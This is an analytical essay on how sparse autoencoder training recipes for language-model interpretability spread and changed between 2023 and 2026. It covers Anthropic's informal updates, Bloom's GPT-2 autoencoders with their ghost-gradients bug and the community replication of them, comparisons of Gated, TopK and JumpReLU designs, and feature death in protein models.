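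In the arXiv version of May 2026, Templeton and colleagues repeat the original paragraphs on training and do not add a methods section. The appendices explain how they found example texts for each feature and how they steered the model, compare two ways of measuring a feature's influence, and list more features relevant to safety. Readers still have to consult the April 2024 note on Anthropic's site for the optimiser's settings.

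### The January 2025 recipe

By January 2025 the team had changed the activation function, the penalty, the starting values and the batch size. Anthropic offered the new recipe as "a useful starting point for external groups", so helping outsiders was an explicit aim. The features are now of the JumpReLU type, for which the team borrowed techniques from a 2024 paper by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues. Each feature has a threshold, $e^{t_i}$, which it learns during training. A value above the threshold passes through unchanged, and anything else becomes zero. For an autoencoder that rebuilds its own input, the loss is:

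$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda_S \sum_i \tanh\big(4 f_i \|W_{d,i}\|_2\big) + \lambda_P \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e^{t_i} - f_i\big)\|W_{d,i}\|_2$$

The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. For a direction of length one, an activation of 0.1 incurs 38% of the full penalty, 0.5 incurs 96%, and anything above 1 incurs nearly all of it. The penalty therefore comes close to counting active features, so training gains almost nothing by shrinking strong ones. The last term puts very slight pressure on silent features, with $\lambda_P$ at 0.000003. Anthropic found it "extremely helpful" for reducing dead features.

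The settings for Adam, gradient clipping and the final learning rate decay are the same as in April. The learning rate is four times higher, at 0.0002, and the batch size has increased to 32,768. The sparsity coefficient now rises throughout training, whereas before it stopped rising after the first 5%. The team now also sets each encoder bias from a sample of the data, so that at the start each of the $m$ features fires on a fraction $10{,}000/m$ of inputs and about 10,000 features fire on every vector. The team thinks this is important for avoiding dead features.

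The post includes no code or results, so a newcomer who follows the recipe exactly has no published L0 or reconstruction error to compare with and can't tell whether the attempt worked. Anthropic also gives no default number of training steps and only mentions scaling laws. This omission matters more than it would have in April, because the sparsity coefficient now rises until the last step. Somebody who plans 400,000 steps and stops halfway has trained an autoencoder with a coefficient that never exceeded half its intended final value.

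Anthropic suggests two values for the coefficient. It first reports using "values of λ_S around 10" and a few paragraphs later calls 20 a reasonable default. One guess is that 10 is the average over a run in which the coefficient rises steadily from 0 to 20. Anthropic gives no results for either value, so readers have to try both.

Other difficulties appear only when somebody starts to write the program:

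- The rule for the encoder biases breaks down for small dictionaries. With 4,096 features, the size that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, each feature would have to fire on 244% of inputs. Beginners are the people most likely to start with a dictionary that small.
- The thresholds' parameter $t$ starts at 0.1. Because $t$ is a logarithm, the threshold itself starts at $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.1. A reader who set the threshold to 0.1 would start eleven times too low.
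- As printed, the last term of the loss uses $f_i$, the activation after the threshold. For a silent feature this is zero whatever the encoder computed, so the term could lower the feature's threshold or shorten its direction but couldn't adjust its encoder weights. Anthropic's name for the term, "pre-act loss", suggests that it meant the value before the threshold.
- The decoder matrix has the wrong dimensions, with no room for the $m$ features. This one is harmless, because a program written that way would normally stop with an error.

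An experienced engineer would get past all four gaps, but two of them would lead to a program that runs without errors and trains a slightly different autoencoder from Anthropic's. One line of the original code would have resolved each.

Anthropic also leaves the history of the new penalty unexplained. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported that a tanh penalty improved the metrics they tracked but made the features less interpretable, "for unknown reasons". Disclosing this was valuable, because a group that measured only L0 and reconstruction error would have mistaken the change for an improvement. Eight months later, a tanh penalty was part of the recommended recipe. The thresholds or the new term for silent features may have fixed the problem, or the team may have come to judge interpretability differently. Anthropic doesn't mention the earlier failure, and again says that it hasn't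 "extensively ablated" its decisions.

### A missing square root

Anthropic corrected a misprint in the January 2025 recipe, which gave $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the layer's width. The recipe draws each decoder weight uniformly at random between $-a$ and $a$, and the misprint makes $a$ too small, by a factor that grows with the width. In a layer of width 2,304, $a$ should be 0.0208 but the misprint makes it 0.00043, so the weights start 48 times too small.

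The effect on a whole feature direction follows from the average square of such a weight, which is $a^2/3$. A direction has $n$ weights, so its length is about

$$\sqrt{n \cdot \frac{a^2}{3}} = a\sqrt{\frac{n}{3}}$$

With the correct range, this is $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58, for a layer of any width. With the misprint, it is $1/\sqrt{3n}$, which is about 0.012 for this layer and smaller for wider layers. A reader who remembered the April note might have suspected an error, since 0.012 is well below the range of 0.05 to 1 that Anthropic recommended there.

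In an autoencoder, the encoder starts as a scaled-down copy of the decoder, so the error makes its weights 48 times too small as well. An input passes through both sets of weights, so the part of the first reconstruction that depends on the input is 48 × 48, or 2,304, times too weak.

It is hard to calculate how much this harms the finished autoencoder. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, almost regardless of how small the gradient is. At a rate of 0.0002, weights that kept moving in a consistent direction could reach their proper size in about a hundred steps, a tiny part of a run of hundreds of thousands. But starting values also influence which features die, and some of those might not recover. Anthropic published no test of the wrong value. Its correction has no date, so readers can't tell how long the misprint had been there. Anyone who had saved the recipe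 earlier would have had to return to the page to learn of the error. If Anthropic had released its training code, readers could have checked the printed range against the one it used.

### Tuning that stayed inside the team

*Towards Monosemanticity* has 25 authors and describes in detail who did what. Two of them, Trenton Bricken and Adly Templeton, searched for good hyperparameters (the settings a researcher chooses before training), repeatedly revised the algorithm, introduced a way to reset dead features and studied how much dataset size mattered. Bricken and colleagues add that it is hard for the other authors to communicate "just how much work" the two put into algorithms and hyperparameters.

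This praise comes from colleagues and doesn't include a number of runs or hours, but it is still good evidence that the settings in the appendix came out of a long search. Bricken and Templeton, who knew the most, drafted that appendix themselves, yet it gives mainly the final settings. For example, it states that a revived feature's encoder vector should have a fifth of the average length, but it doesn't report what happened at a tenth or a half. Someone whose model needed a different value wouldn't know whether to try a larger or smaller one.

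Academic papers seldom record this kind of practical knowledge either, and some of it is hard to write down. The contribution statement in *Scaling Monosemanticity* gives some idea of how much there was by 2024. Templeton and colleagues credit Tom Conerly with pushing for a standard set of baseline runs, which the team repeated regularly to check that nothing had accidentally got worse. They attribute the improvements in the algorithm to "many experiments". Other entries cover splitting one autoencoder across several chips, shuffling a far larger set of activations, and loading data fast enough to keep training from stalling. Conerly and Templeton also found and fixed bugs in the machine learning code, but the statement doesn't describe them, so a newcomer with the same bugs would have had to find them independently.

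## Did fast, informal posts speed other groups up?

Anthropic's notes gave incomplete advice, but Joseph Bloom credited them with saving him a lot of time. Bloom was a trainee at MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, where he worked with Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy. On 2 February 2024 he released twelve sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, an old open model that interpretability researchers know well, one for the residual stream at each layer. He shared the weights and training code, and explained how he had trained the autoencoders in a forum post, *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024).

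### From 20 hours to three

A week before the release, Bloom had needed 20 hours and around $10 to train an autoencoder with about 50,000 features on 1 billion tokens. Each new autoencoder had about 25,000 features and took 3 hours to train on 300 million tokens, with similar L0, explained variance and recovered loss. At those rates, training autoencoders for all twelve layers would take 36 hours and cost $18, down from 240 hours and $120.

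Bloom attributed the improvement to three changes. The first was ghost gradients, which add a loss term that pushes dead features towards whatever the autoencoder has failed to reconstruct. He had learned of them only the previous week, from Anthropic's January update. The second was a learning rate warm-up, which Conmy had found kept features alive early in training. The third was to start the decoder bias at the geometric median of the activations, a kind of average that outliers affect less. Anthropic had recommended this almost four months earlier, in *Towards Monosemanticity* in October 2023, but Bloom admits that he "simply hadn't implemented it" because he had so many other ideas to try.

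Simple arithmetic casts doubt on the credit he gave to ghost gradients. Most of the autoencoder's computation goes into multiplying activation vectors by the encoder and decoder matrices, so its cost grows with the number of tokens multiplied by the number of features. Bloom had cut both:

$$\frac{1{,}000 \text{ million}}{300 \text{ million}} \times \frac{50{,}000}{25{,}000} \approx 6.7$$

The actual speed-up was also about 6.7 times (20 hours divided by 3 hours), so on this estimate the whole saving came from a shorter run with a smaller dictionary.

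The match is probably partly coincidence. Some of the training time goes to running GPT-2 to produce the activations, and that time depends only on the number of tokens. If it made up half of the original 20 hours, the new run should have taken 4.5 hours. Anthropic also estimated that ghost gradients roughly double the autoencoder's compute, though in Bloom's runs the extra term stayed at zero until some feature had not activated for 5,000 steps. Bloom gives a second figure for the old training time, "12+ hours", which makes the speed-up about fourfold. It is safest to say only that training became several times faster.

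Ghost gradients could still have been responsible indirectly. Under the old method, Bloom reset dead features three times during a run, and after each reset the loss jumped and took a long time to settle. Without resets, he could stop training much earlier. If fewer features died, a smaller dictionary could also hold as many live features.

### The bug

This explanation lasted one night. A reader noticed that Bloom's code computed ghost gradients incorrectly.

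A dead feature has a negative value before the ReLU. The ReLU turns that value into zero and has zero slope there, so training can't adjust the feature's encoder weights. Ghost gradients replace the ReLU with an exponential function, whose slope is always positive, so training can push the feature back towards firing. At −2, for example, the exponential and its slope are both 0.135. Bloom's code applied the ReLU before the exponential. Every negative value therefore gave exp(0) = 1, with a slope of zero, so the new term had no effect on a dead feature's encoder weights.

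Bloom then ran some ablations and reported his conclusions without figures. A correct version of ghost gradients reduced the number of dead features, but so did shrinking the dictionary. He had shrunk it just after he thought he had got ghost gradients working, which hid the bug.

The released autoencoders therefore amount to an accidental ablation of ghost gradients, since the technique's main mechanism was broken when they were trained. They still trained in three hours and had essentially no dead features in layers 6 to 11, though 14% to 20% were dead in layers 0 to 3. Anthropic's note does seem to have helped Bloom, but indirectly. He believed that ghost gradients had solved the problem of dead features, so he stopped resetting them and tried a run that used much less compute, which worked despite the broken mechanism. Someone who had never heard of ghost gradients could have saved the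 same compute by trying a smaller dictionary and fewer tokens.

Bloom could have afforded a proper test of ghost gradients before publication. Training once at each combination of the two dictionary sizes and two training lengths would have taken about 20, 10, 6 and 3 hours, or 39 hours in total. Doing each run with and without ghost gradients would have doubled that to 78 hours, a little over three days on one graphics card, and cost about $39 at his rate. Ghost gradients would have made little or no difference, a strong hint that something was wrong. But after he posted the code, a stranger found the bug overnight for free.

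Bloom didn't correct the claim everywhere. He put a notice at the top of the post and edited some of the text, but further down he still credits ghost gradients for the low proportion of dead features. His download page for the weights, *GPT2 Small SAEs*, includes the sentence "To avoid dead neurons, we use ghost gradients" and doesn't mention the bug. In his training log, *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, he had recorded "very strange oscillations" when training with ghost gradients and judged them harmless. It is unclear whether the bug caused them.

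Like Bloom, Anthropic had problems with its implementation. In February 2024 it reported that a bug had wrongly marked every feature as dead at the start of training, but had also improved the training loss.

### A failed replication in the comments

Sam Marks, who had trained autoencoders on another small model with his own code, picked two of Bloom's layers more or less at random and evaluated them independently. He got these results:

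| Measure | Layer 1, Bloom | Layer 1, Marks | Layer 7, Bloom | Layer 7, Marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 14.7 | 17.5 | 57.3 | 65.4 |
| Variance explained | 98% | 92% | 93% | 82% |
| Live features | 83% | 54% | 100% | 95% |
| Prediction loss with the autoencoder in place | 3.33 | 5.95 | 3.45 | 4.29 |

Without an autoencoder, GPT-2 Small has a prediction loss of about 3.3, which is a perplexity of about 27. Bloom's figure for layer 1 corresponds to a perplexity of about 28 and Marks's to about 380, so one of them had apparently made a serious mistake.

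Marks could explain the smaller gaps. Bloom had forgotten to subtract the mean when he calculated the variance, and Marks had counted live features on only 8,192 tokens, too few to catch the rare ones. For the gap in prediction loss, Marks thought it equally likely that the bug was his or Bloom's. Bloom reran his evaluation on more data, got nearly the same numbers, and put 80% on a simple bug somewhere. Marks switched to OpenWebText, the dataset Bloom had trained on, and his result for layer 1 got worse. Bloom then loaded one of Marks's autoencoders, got terrible results, and decided that they treated the decoder bias differently. Marks pointed to the lines in his code that showed otherwise. When Bloom tried his correction on the rest of Marks's residual stream autoencoders, it helped with only some of them, and he withdrew the explanation as too hasty.

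Logan Riggs, a third researcher, had got numbers closer to Bloom's, and he found why Marks's differed. Bloom had trained and tested on passages of 128 tokens, while Marks had tested on passages of any length. When Marks limited his passages to 128 tokens, he reproduced Bloom's results. Both had measured correctly, but the autoencoders worked badly on longer passages.

Bloom's list of settings includes the learning rate, the sparsity coefficient, the dataset and the size of the buffer that held activations for shuffling, but not the length of the training passages. Anyone who used the autoencoders on ordinary documents needed to know that length, because GPT-2 accepts up to 1,024 tokens, and seven-eighths of the positions in a full-length passage lie beyond the range Bloom trained on. The length now appears in the *0-RES-JB* listing on Neuronpedia, a site where people browse features.

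Marks's own autoencoders, trained on Pythia-70M, didn't have this problem. He suggested that GPT-2's way of encoding token positions might be the cause, or that training on passages of varying length had prevented the problem in his. Another commenter thought the failure required both GPT-2's position encoding and short training passages. Bloom said he would try longer passages. By 27 February he and Evan Anders had published a systematic test of the same autoencoders. They found that errors rose steeply after 128 tokens, especially in the early layers. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2025 journal paper, cites their forum post alongside work from Anthropic and OpenAI.

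### A loss with three readings

The commenters never settled exactly which loss Bloom had trained with. His post describes it as mean squared error plus a penalty on the sum of feature activations, with a coefficient of 0.00008 at every layer. Activations grow larger in later layers, so the effect of a fixed coefficient depends on how each part of the loss grows with them. Three people read it in three ways. The last column shows what happens if the activations triple in size:

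| Reader | How the reader understood the error term | Error and penalty when activations triple |
|---|---|---|
| Georg Lang, whose point Bloom relays in the post | Plain squared error | 9 times and 3 times |
| Marks | Squared error divided by the variance | Unchanged and 3 times |
| A later commenter, quoting a line of code | Squared error divided by the size of the activation vector | 3 times and 3 times |

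If Lang is right, the fixed coefficient encourages sparsity less strongly in later layers. On Marks's reading it does so more strongly, and on the third reading equally strongly in every layer. The square root in the line of code distinguishes the third reading from Marks's. The later commenter asked why it was there, and nobody in the thread replied. The code may have changed between the comments, but a newcomer trying to use the same coefficient on a different model still couldn't tell from the prose how to rescale it.

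Marks also noticed that he and Bloom had both averaged the squared errors across the entries of the activation vector, whereas the usual definition sums them. Anthropic had explained its version of this choice in a note in *Towards Monosemanticity*. To switch to the usual definition without changing the balance, Bloom would have to multiply his coefficient by 768 and Marks his by 512.

Another reader objected to Bloom's description of the reconstruction scores as "pretty good". As the reader remembered it, an increase of 0.3 in prediction loss is about the difference between a model with 2.8 billion parameters and one with 410 million. Another commenter thought this was probably about right, but pointed out that the two losses couldn't really be compared because the datasets and tokenizers differed. Bloom welcomed the reference point and proposed saying instead that the scores were good compared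 with his previous results, but the post still has the original wording.

Few referees would have loaded the weights of a set of GPT-2 autoencoders and compared implementations line by line. But the thread worked because Marks and Riggs already had working code and Bloom kept answering. A forum can't guarantee readers like that, and it is hard to tell a post that nobody has checked from one that has held up under checking.

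### Anthropic tests its competitors' designs

Ideas also spread quickly between the large laboratories. Google DeepMind published Gated autoencoders in April 2024, and OpenAI published TopK autoencoders in early June. Anthropic published its own test of both in its June update.

The replication confirmed that both designs improved the trade-off between L0 and reconstruction error, but the team was more concerned about interpretability. Its tanh penalty had improved the same trade-off while producing many features that fired too often. OpenAI had compared the interpretability of TopK autoencoders at different settings, but had not compared it with that of standard or Gated autoencoders.

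The new designs did have more features that fired often. At nearly the same L0, the Gated autoencoder had 4,998 features that were active on more than one token in a thousand, compared with 360 in the standard one. The Gated autoencoder had fewer features that were active on more than one token in a hundred, 8 compared with 13, but a TopK autoencoder with K set to 50 had 261.

To find out whether the features made sense, team members scored 100 of them without knowing which autoencoder each came from. They rated how consistently a feature fired on one theme and how complex the theme was, both from 1 to 5. They hid each feature's weakest activations, which differ enough between designs that a scorer could have guessed the source. The scores showed no discernible difference between designs. If the team divided the features evenly, each autoencoder had about 25, so only a large difference would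 have been detectable. The team also warned that its error bars were probably too narrow. An automated test on 200 to 250 features from each of four runs gave a similar result.

Anthropic acknowledged that it had tuned the new designs less than its standard autoencoders and had, for example, left out OpenAI's method of preventing dead features. This strengthens the main finding, since the new designs still outperformed the standard ones. But it greatly weakens the finding that TopK and Gated performed about equally well, because nobody knows how much each would have gained from more tuning. Anthropic also let feature directions vary in length in the Gated autoencoder but not in the TopK one.

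The test also led Anthropic to reconsider its own tanh penalty. At high values of K, dozens of features fired on more than one token in ten and seemed largely uninterpretable, but the frequent features in a very sparse TopK run looked fine. The team concluded that the penalty "may not have been as pathological as previously thought", at least for large and very sparse dictionaries. This helps explain why a tanh penalty returned in the January 2025 recipe, though Anthropic gives no reason for it there.

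### How fast is fast?

The dated cases look like this:

| Published | Date | Taken up or tested by | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's advice on the decoder bias | October 2023 | Bloom | Late January 2024 |
| Anthropic's ghost gradients | January 2024 | Bloom, with a bug | Late January 2024 |
| Anthropic's ghost gradients | January 2024 | Google DeepMind, which had to modify them | Reported 19 April 2024 |
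| Bloom's autoencoders | 2 February 2024 | Marks, Riggs and other commenters | By 27 February 2024 |
| Google DeepMind's Gated autoencoders | April 2024 | Anthropic | June 2024 |
| OpenAI's TopK autoencoders | June 2024 | Anthropic | June 2024 |

Conferences are much slower. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* appeared at ICLR in April 2025, ten months after its preprint. The Gated autoencoders paper appeared at NeurIPS in December 2024, eight months after its preprint. Reviewing for ICLR 2025 alone lasted from the start of October to late January. If Anthropic had submitted ghost gradients to a conference in January 2024, referees would probably still have been reviewing the method in March, when Anthropic reported that it no longer saw a meaningful benefit from it.

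This comparison overstates the advantage of blog posts, however, because researchers in this field rarely wait for a conference to share their work. The Gated and TopK papers were both preprints, and Anthropic tested their methods within weeks or a couple of months. A web article saves little time over a preprint. Informal posts have a clearer advantage for results like ghost gradients, which Anthropic described in less than a page and would probably not have turned into a paper.

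Bloom's release spread quickly too. The forum lists 19 later posts that link to it, eight of them from the first eleven weeks. Some of these links may be passing mentions, but one of the eight, a long post on autoencoders' reconstruction errors, used Bloom's autoencoders for most of its experiments.

Anthropic also learned from outsiders. While replicating *Towards Monosemanticity*, Nanda noticed that the encoder weights of the very rarely active features all pointed in nearly the same direction. In February 2024 Anthropic suggested that this happened because these features put almost all their weight on neurons that are always weakly active. Because the autoencoder subtracted the decoder's bias from its input, weights on those neurons acted as an extra way to turn a feature off. By April Anthropic had stopped subtracting the bias, though it didn't give this as the reason.

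### What Bloom might have done without the note

The dates show that methods reached other groups within weeks and that readers corrected mistakes quickly, but not how long those groups would have taken otherwise. Bloom already had the warm-up from Conmy before he heard of ghost gradients, and the bug suggests that he didn't need ghost gradients for his cheaper runs. He might otherwise have tried a smaller dictionary only a week later than he did, or not for months.

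Bloom also had help that most newcomers lacked, including two mentors experienced with sparse autoencoders. When a commenter asked why his code refilled and reshuffled its store of activations so often, the answer was that "Neel was advised by the authors", presumably Anthropic's team, to keep tokens from the same text apart. *Towards Monosemanticity* mentions shuffling, but Nanda had also heard from people who had done it. Other trainees in Bloom's cohort wrote *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small*, an interim report that they released with their autoencoders so that people doing related work at the same time could use them. They reported that moving up from a two-layer model hadn't needed much iteration, but they could ask the same people for advice. Somebody with only the public posts might have progressed much more slowly.

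The record also overrepresents advice that worked. People thank those whose advice helped them, but seldom write a post about a week they spent on a trick that didn't work. Google DeepMind's report on its trouble with ghost gradients is an exception, and it came from a team that had chosen to publish negative results.

The speed-up depends on whether the autoencoders that took less compute to train were as good as the old ones. Bloom compared them on L0, explained variance, recovered loss and how often features fired. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), including Bloom, Marks, Conmy and Nanda, criticise most earlier research for relying on proxy metrics whose practical relevance is unclear, and propose eight measures. Bloom's post doesn't include tests of this kind on the 20-hour autoencoders, so they may have been better in ways he didn't measure.

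## What did newcomers have to work out again for themselves?

Newcomers had to work out some training details by trial and error because nobody had published them. They also repeated work that had been published. Some of the published advice went out of date within weeks, some had hardly any users, and some held only for the kind of model its authors had studied. Fuller disclosure would have helped with only part of this.

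### Nanda's replication

Neel Nanda repeated the central experiment of *Towards Monosemanticity* on an open one-layer model soon after the article came out in October 2023. The core result held, and six of the first eight ordinary features he looked at seemed interpretable. But about 60% of his features fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. In the autoencoder that Anthropic had studied most closely, 4% of features were dead and another 7% were ultra-rare. Nanda's rare features contributed almost nothing, and removing them lowered the recovered loss only from 92% to 91%. Because about 40% of his features were in ordinary use, compared with 89% of Anthropic's, he would have needed a dictionary about 2.2 times as large to get the same number of useful features.

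Nanda suspected that his ultra-rare features came from the way he reset features. Bricken and colleagues had described their method step by step, but he considered it a "complex scheme" and simply gave the rarest features new starting weights every 120 million tokens. His explanation was a guess, and his setup also differed in other ways. His layer had 2,048 neurons to Anthropic's 512, and he describes training on about 2 billion tokens, where Anthropic had used 8 billion. Anthropic had also found that most features became ultra-rare in its very wide autoencoders.

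Anthropic had described in detail the step that Nanda skipped, but he had no code to copy and no ablation showing how much the complicated version improved on a simple one.

He also ran into problems that the article hadn't prepared him for. His code reset features that fired less often than a cut-off, but after about 1.6 billion tokens his rare features began to fire slightly more often and passed it, so the code stopped resetting them. Their encoder vectors nearly all pointed in the same direction, so he trained a new autoencoder that couldn't use that direction. The new autoencoder produced another cluster of rare features along a different one. When he moved to a two-layer model with the same settings, he got truly dead features and few rare ones, though he had also switched from training on the layer's neurons to training on its output.

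### What the ghost gradients note left out

In January 2024 Anthropic explained ghost gradients in unusually clear numbered steps, and specified that a feature counts as dead after being inactive for 2 million tokens. Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* shows how much a well-equipped team still had to work out for itself.

Google DeepMind's training runs occasionally diverged. The team traced this to features marked as dead that still sometimes fired strongly. Ghost gradients use an exponential function, which turns an input of 10 into about 22,000, while an ordinary ReLU would leave it at 10. The team capped the exponential's output at 1 for positive inputs and had no further trouble. Anthropic doesn't mention this failure and may never have encountered it.

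The strength of the extra loss was a second problem. Anthropic scales it to match the ordinary reconstruction loss, however many features are dead, so a single dead feature gets the whole push, while a thousand get about a thousandth each. Google DeepMind noticed this by differentiating the formula, and corrected it by multiplying the extra loss by the fraction of features that are dead. In a dictionary of 10,000 features, each dead feature then gets a ten-thousandth of the original push, whether 1,000 features are dead or only one. With this correction, ghost gradients did about as well as resetting, while the original version had done worse.

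The correction also suggested why Anthropic's bug, which applied ghost gradients to every feature "for the first K steps of training", had improved the loss. Anthropic didn't give a value for K. Google DeepMind tried values up to 100,000 steps and found that larger values helped the original version but made no difference to the corrected one. The team conjectured that the bug had helped by spreading an oversized push over more features.

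Publishing a value for K would have saved outsiders from having to search for one. The correction was new, though, and the team tested it on models ranging from one layer to 2.8 billion parameters. Anthropic had already lost interest in the method by the time the team published its results.

### Four months of changing advice

Between January and April 2024, Anthropic changed its training advice every month. The table shows an estimate of what a small group would have done if it had followed each update as it appeared.

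| Update | Main news | A follower's likely response | Estimated computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Ghost gradients work "significantly better" than resetting | Program the extra loss and compare it with resetting | 30 hours |
| February | The bug helps; ghost gradients make little difference on larger models; a list of other tips | Try ghost gradients on all features at the start, a new optimiser setting, and pruning | 45 hours |
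| March | Several earlier tips no longer help, because of unpublished changes | Wait, or drop the tips without a replacement | None |
| April | A new recipe with neither resetting nor ghost gradients | Rewrite the loss and starting weights, then tune again | 41 hours |

The estimate assumes that training an autoencoder for GPT-2 Small on 300 million tokens takes three hours, as it did for Bloom, and that each option is tested at five sparsity coefficients. Each option then takes 15 hours. The April recipe uses up to 819 million activation vectors by default, so each of its runs would take about eight hours. The total is 116 hours, or roughly $58 at Bloom's rate. About 60 of those hours would have gone to testing tips that Anthropic no longer used by April.

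For a model this small, the wasted computing cost about $30. The researcher's time mattered far more, since every tip required new code, which could introduce bugs like the one that broke Bloom's ghost gradients. On a larger model, both the computing bill and the time spent would rise.

The March update was the hardest for outsiders to act on. Anthropic wrote that the earlier tips had been improvements "to the training process we used at the time", and that bug fixes and other changes had since made them unnecessary. It planned to publish those changes once it had "vetted them further". Outsiders were still using something close to the old process. If they dropped the tips, their autoencoders might get worse, and if they kept them, they would be maintaining code they would soon discard. Waiting was probably the best choice, but nobody outside Anthropic knew it would take only a month.

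Google DeepMind tried several of Anthropic's February tips and, as it reported on 19 April, adopted only one. The tip was to set Adam's beta1 to 0, so that the optimiser follows only the latest gradient instead of an average over roughly the last ten. Anthropic had changed its mind about this by March, and its April recipe gives the usual value of 0.9. Google DeepMind's choice wasn't necessarily a mistake, because it had found that the setting sometimes helped and otherwise made no difference, and the rest of its code was different. A tip can stop working because something else in the program has changed, which is hard to see when both the tip and the change are published without ablations.

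Some discarded ideas were later used again. Anthropic noted in June that OpenAI had used a variant of ghost gradients to prevent dead features in its TopK autoencoders. In February 2024, Anthropic concluded after much effort that a tanh penalty "no longer seems promising", but eleven months later it recommended a recipe with one. A newcomer who followed every note would have adopted one method just before Anthropic dropped it and abandoned another that Anthropic later revived.

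Anthropic had asked readers to treat the notes like remarks at a lab meeting, announced its changes of mind, and later put notices on the old pages, so these reversals don't suggest bad faith. But a colleague at a lab meeting can ask which other changes made a tip unnecessary, while outsiders had to wait for the next update.

### The JumpReLU recipe that few people tried

Anthropic's JumpReLU recipe had the opposite problem. It was good advice, at least according to one experienced user, and hardly anybody took it up.

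Anthropic published the recipe in January 2025. In August, *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) used it for some of its experiments. Between then and early October, either Chanin or Garriga-Alonso wrote a LessWrong post titled *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*. A public endorsement therefore took seven to nine months to appear, whereas Bloom had tried ghost gradients within about a week of hearing of them.

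The post's author thinks the community "basically shrugged and ignored" the recipe because Anthropic had supplied no sample code, benchmarks or theoretical justification. Two shared training libraries already contained Google DeepMind's version of JumpReLU, and most people preferred BatchTopK, which is easier to train.

The author had struggled with Google DeepMind's version. It needed about 2 billion tokens, and the L0 barely fell for roughly the first billion, even with a higher sparsity coefficient, so training looked broken. It never worked on a toy model. Anthropic's version responded to the coefficient, needed far fewer tokens and worked on toy models. This is one person's experience, without a side-by-side comparison of the two versions. Google DeepMind had trained its own suite of JumpReLU autoencoders on 4 to 16 billion tokens each, so a slow first billion may not have mattered much.

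The two laboratories had also reached opposite conclusions about a central detail of JumpReLU training. A JumpReLU feature switches on abruptly at its threshold, so training needs an artificial slope there to determine which way to move the threshold. A member of Google DeepMind's team commented under *JumpReLU SAEs early access to Gemma 2 SAEs* that using artificial slopes for the other parameters too had worked less well than using them only for the threshold. Anthropic lets the gradient reach all the parameters, but its printed formulas define an artificial slope only for the threshold, so it isn't clear exactly how. Neither team published the comparison behind its choice, so newcomers had to run their own.

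Missing code only partly explains the slow uptake. Anthropic had also published ghost gradients without code or benchmark figures, and people implemented them almost immediately. Dead features were an unsolved problem for nearly everyone in early 2024, but by 2025 anyone unhappy with JumpReLU could switch to BatchTopK. The withdrawals of 2024 may also have made people warier of Anthropic's advice, though this explanation isn't in the post.

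*Sparse but Wrong* supplied some of the missing evidence. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a toy model with 50 known features, of which 11 are active on average. They trained autoencoders on it with Anthropic's recipe at many sparsity coefficients, a check that a newcomer could repeat in an afternoon. Over a wide range of coefficients, the L0 settled near 11, which they call "a testament to Anthropic's JumpReLU SAE training method".

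Another of their experiments may help explain why Anthropic's recipe works. They changed the L0 of a BatchTopK autoencoder during training. When L0 fell from 20 to 11, the autoencoder found the true features, but when it rose from 2 to 11, many features stayed wrong. L0 also falls during training in Anthropic's recipe, which starts with about 10,000 active features and a penalty of zero. Anthropic justified the high starting point only as a way to avoid dead features. The experiment used a different design, so it is an inference that the recipe works for the same reason.

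### A hint about L0

The main claim in *Sparse but Wrong* is that people usually train sparse autoencoders with too low an L0. An autoencoder limited to 5 features on data that contain 11 can reduce its error by blending features that tend to occur together. In the toy model, an autoencoder trained this way had a squared error of 2.73, while one built from the true features had 4.88 at the same L0. Somebody who used the usual charts to find the lowest error at a small L0 would choose the wrong autoencoder.

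Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained autoencoders on layers of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The autoencoders with an L0 of around 200 did best on sparse probing, a test of whether a few features are enough to recognise a known concept. Many of the public autoencoders they looked up had an L0 below 100.

Google DeepMind had published a strong hint of this sixteen months earlier. In one of its April 2024 snippets, the team replaced the encoders of trained dictionaries with a stronger algorithm for choosing which features should be active. On a one-layer model, the dictionary trained at an L0 of 99 gave the best results, even when the algorithm was limited to far fewer active features. Google DeepMind called the finding striking and suggested perhaps training at a higher L0 and reducing it afterwards.

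The introduction to *Sparse but Wrong* credits two 2025 papers with the observation that low L0 hurts, and doesn't mention the snippet. Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, is an author of both, so the idea may have spread more through personal contact than through the post. A reader without such contacts would have had to find a few paragraphs in the middle of a long page of unrelated reports.

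### Advice that depended on the model

No training recipe could have covered every model. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained TopK autoencoders with the same settings on models of language, images, proteins and genomes. Almost no features died on GPT-2, but 72% died on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. On ESM3, a protein model, the share ranged from under 20% in some layers to over 80% in others.

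The cause lies in the activations. In the worst layers, a few entries of the activation vector are large and nearly constant, whatever the input. The value a feature computes before the ReLU splits into a fixed part and a part that varies with the input:

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \mu + w \cdot (x - \mu)$$

Here $w$ is the feature's encoder vector and $\mu$ is the average activation vector. If one entry of $x$ is always about 1,000 and the others vary by about 1, a weight of −0.01 on that entry subtracts about 10 for every input. No ordinary input can make up for this, so the feature is dead before training starts. A weight of +0.01 keeps the feature on for every input, which makes it nearly as useless.

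Simon and colleagues measure the problem with $\gamma$, the length of the average vector divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. They derive the share of features that start out permanently below zero:

$$P = \Phi(-C/\gamma)$$

$\Phi$ gives the area under a standard bell curve to the left of a value, and $C$ is about 4.26 for a check on 100,000 inputs. At a $\gamma$ of 1, the formula predicts that about one feature in 100,000 is dead at the start. It predicts 30% for the ESM3 layer studied most closely, where $\gamma$ is about 8, and 39% for AlphaFold3, where it is about 15. TopK autoencoders have many more dead features, because the features that the fixed part favours are selected on every input. Training can in principle revive dead features by learning the average, but in synthetic data with a $\gamma$ of 30 or more, at least 75% of features were still dead after 2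 million steps.

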